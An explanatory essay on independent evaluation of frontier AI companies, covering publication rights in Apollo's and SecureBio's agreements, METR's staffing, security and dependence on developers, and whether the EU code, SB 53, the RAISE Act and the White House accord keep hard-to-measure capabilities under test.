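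Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, but the agreement also has an awkward restriction: Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

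Attestation protects the company from rumours and from staff who are mistaken. But it also lets an employee who privately doubts a rule-out influence the public report only if OpenAI confirms the doubt or Apollo finds other evidence for it. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey shows how much such doubts can matter. A fairer rule might let evaluators report anonymous opinions as opinions while requiring attestation for facts.

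Outside evaluators of dangerous biology currently have some of the weakest publication rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, needs the company's approval to publish. The hazardous material justifies some control, but biology is also the area where questions about a model's capabilities are most likely to stay unresolved for a long time. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

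### Security, staffing and dependence

Every outsider with access to secrets is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds unreleased models or dangerous biology results is a more attractive target, so its security has to be nearly as strong as the developer's. Developers can avoid some of this risk by having evaluators work on company equipment, as the six METR employees at Anthropic do.

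Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that such a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors at the largest banks. Krell replies that bank supervisors have larger teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades.

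His objection is strong against any claim that six people can audit the whole company, but weaker against having a team investigate one question. METR, for example, produced a useful estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in 11 weeks. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money may not be its main constraint. Evaluators also need people who understand frontier research, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

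The hardest problem to solve is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, but companies give it free access to their models and decide which evaluators get access. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report might find the next developer less willing to grant access, even if nobody threatens it.

Outside evaluators depend heavily on companies' cooperation. Companies took part in 19 of the 22 assessments listed in METR's *Featured Research*, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. Without a company's cooperation, an evaluator can test the company's public products but not its unreleased models. Apollo Research (2026) notes that companies have given evaluators access before release voluntarily.

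Developers could reduce evaluators' dependence on them by committing to a fixed period of access that they cannot end because of a finding. Someone other than management could also choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report. A government could go further by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

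### Whether the law keeps an evaluation open

To stop a developer from ending an evaluation by declaring it impossible, a rule could require an outsider to confirm that no useful test exists, or require the developer to treat an unresolved capability as present. Existing rules mostly require less than this.

The EU comes closest. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirement to evaluate the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. They also commit to going ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty in their assessments. A failed test therefore doesn't excuse them from justifying the release. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the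 code is vague about how much access evaluators should get.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but they don't have to involve any. The law doesn't prevent a framework from letting the company abandon a test as impossible. It does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a developer that knew of a workable test and denied that one existed. The ban excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so it probably wouldn't cover an honest overstatement, such as calling a whole group of tests saturated because one of them is.

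New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and leaves much the same gap. METR's guide to the rules for staff at AI companies also covers Illinois SB 315, another law on frontier developers. Whether SB 315 closes the gap depends on who decides under the law that a test can't be done, and what the developer must do next.

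The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't compel a developer to keep testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, but the first assessments under those agreements concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A company could complete all of them and still not investigate a dangerous capability because its own staff had decided that nobody could measure it.
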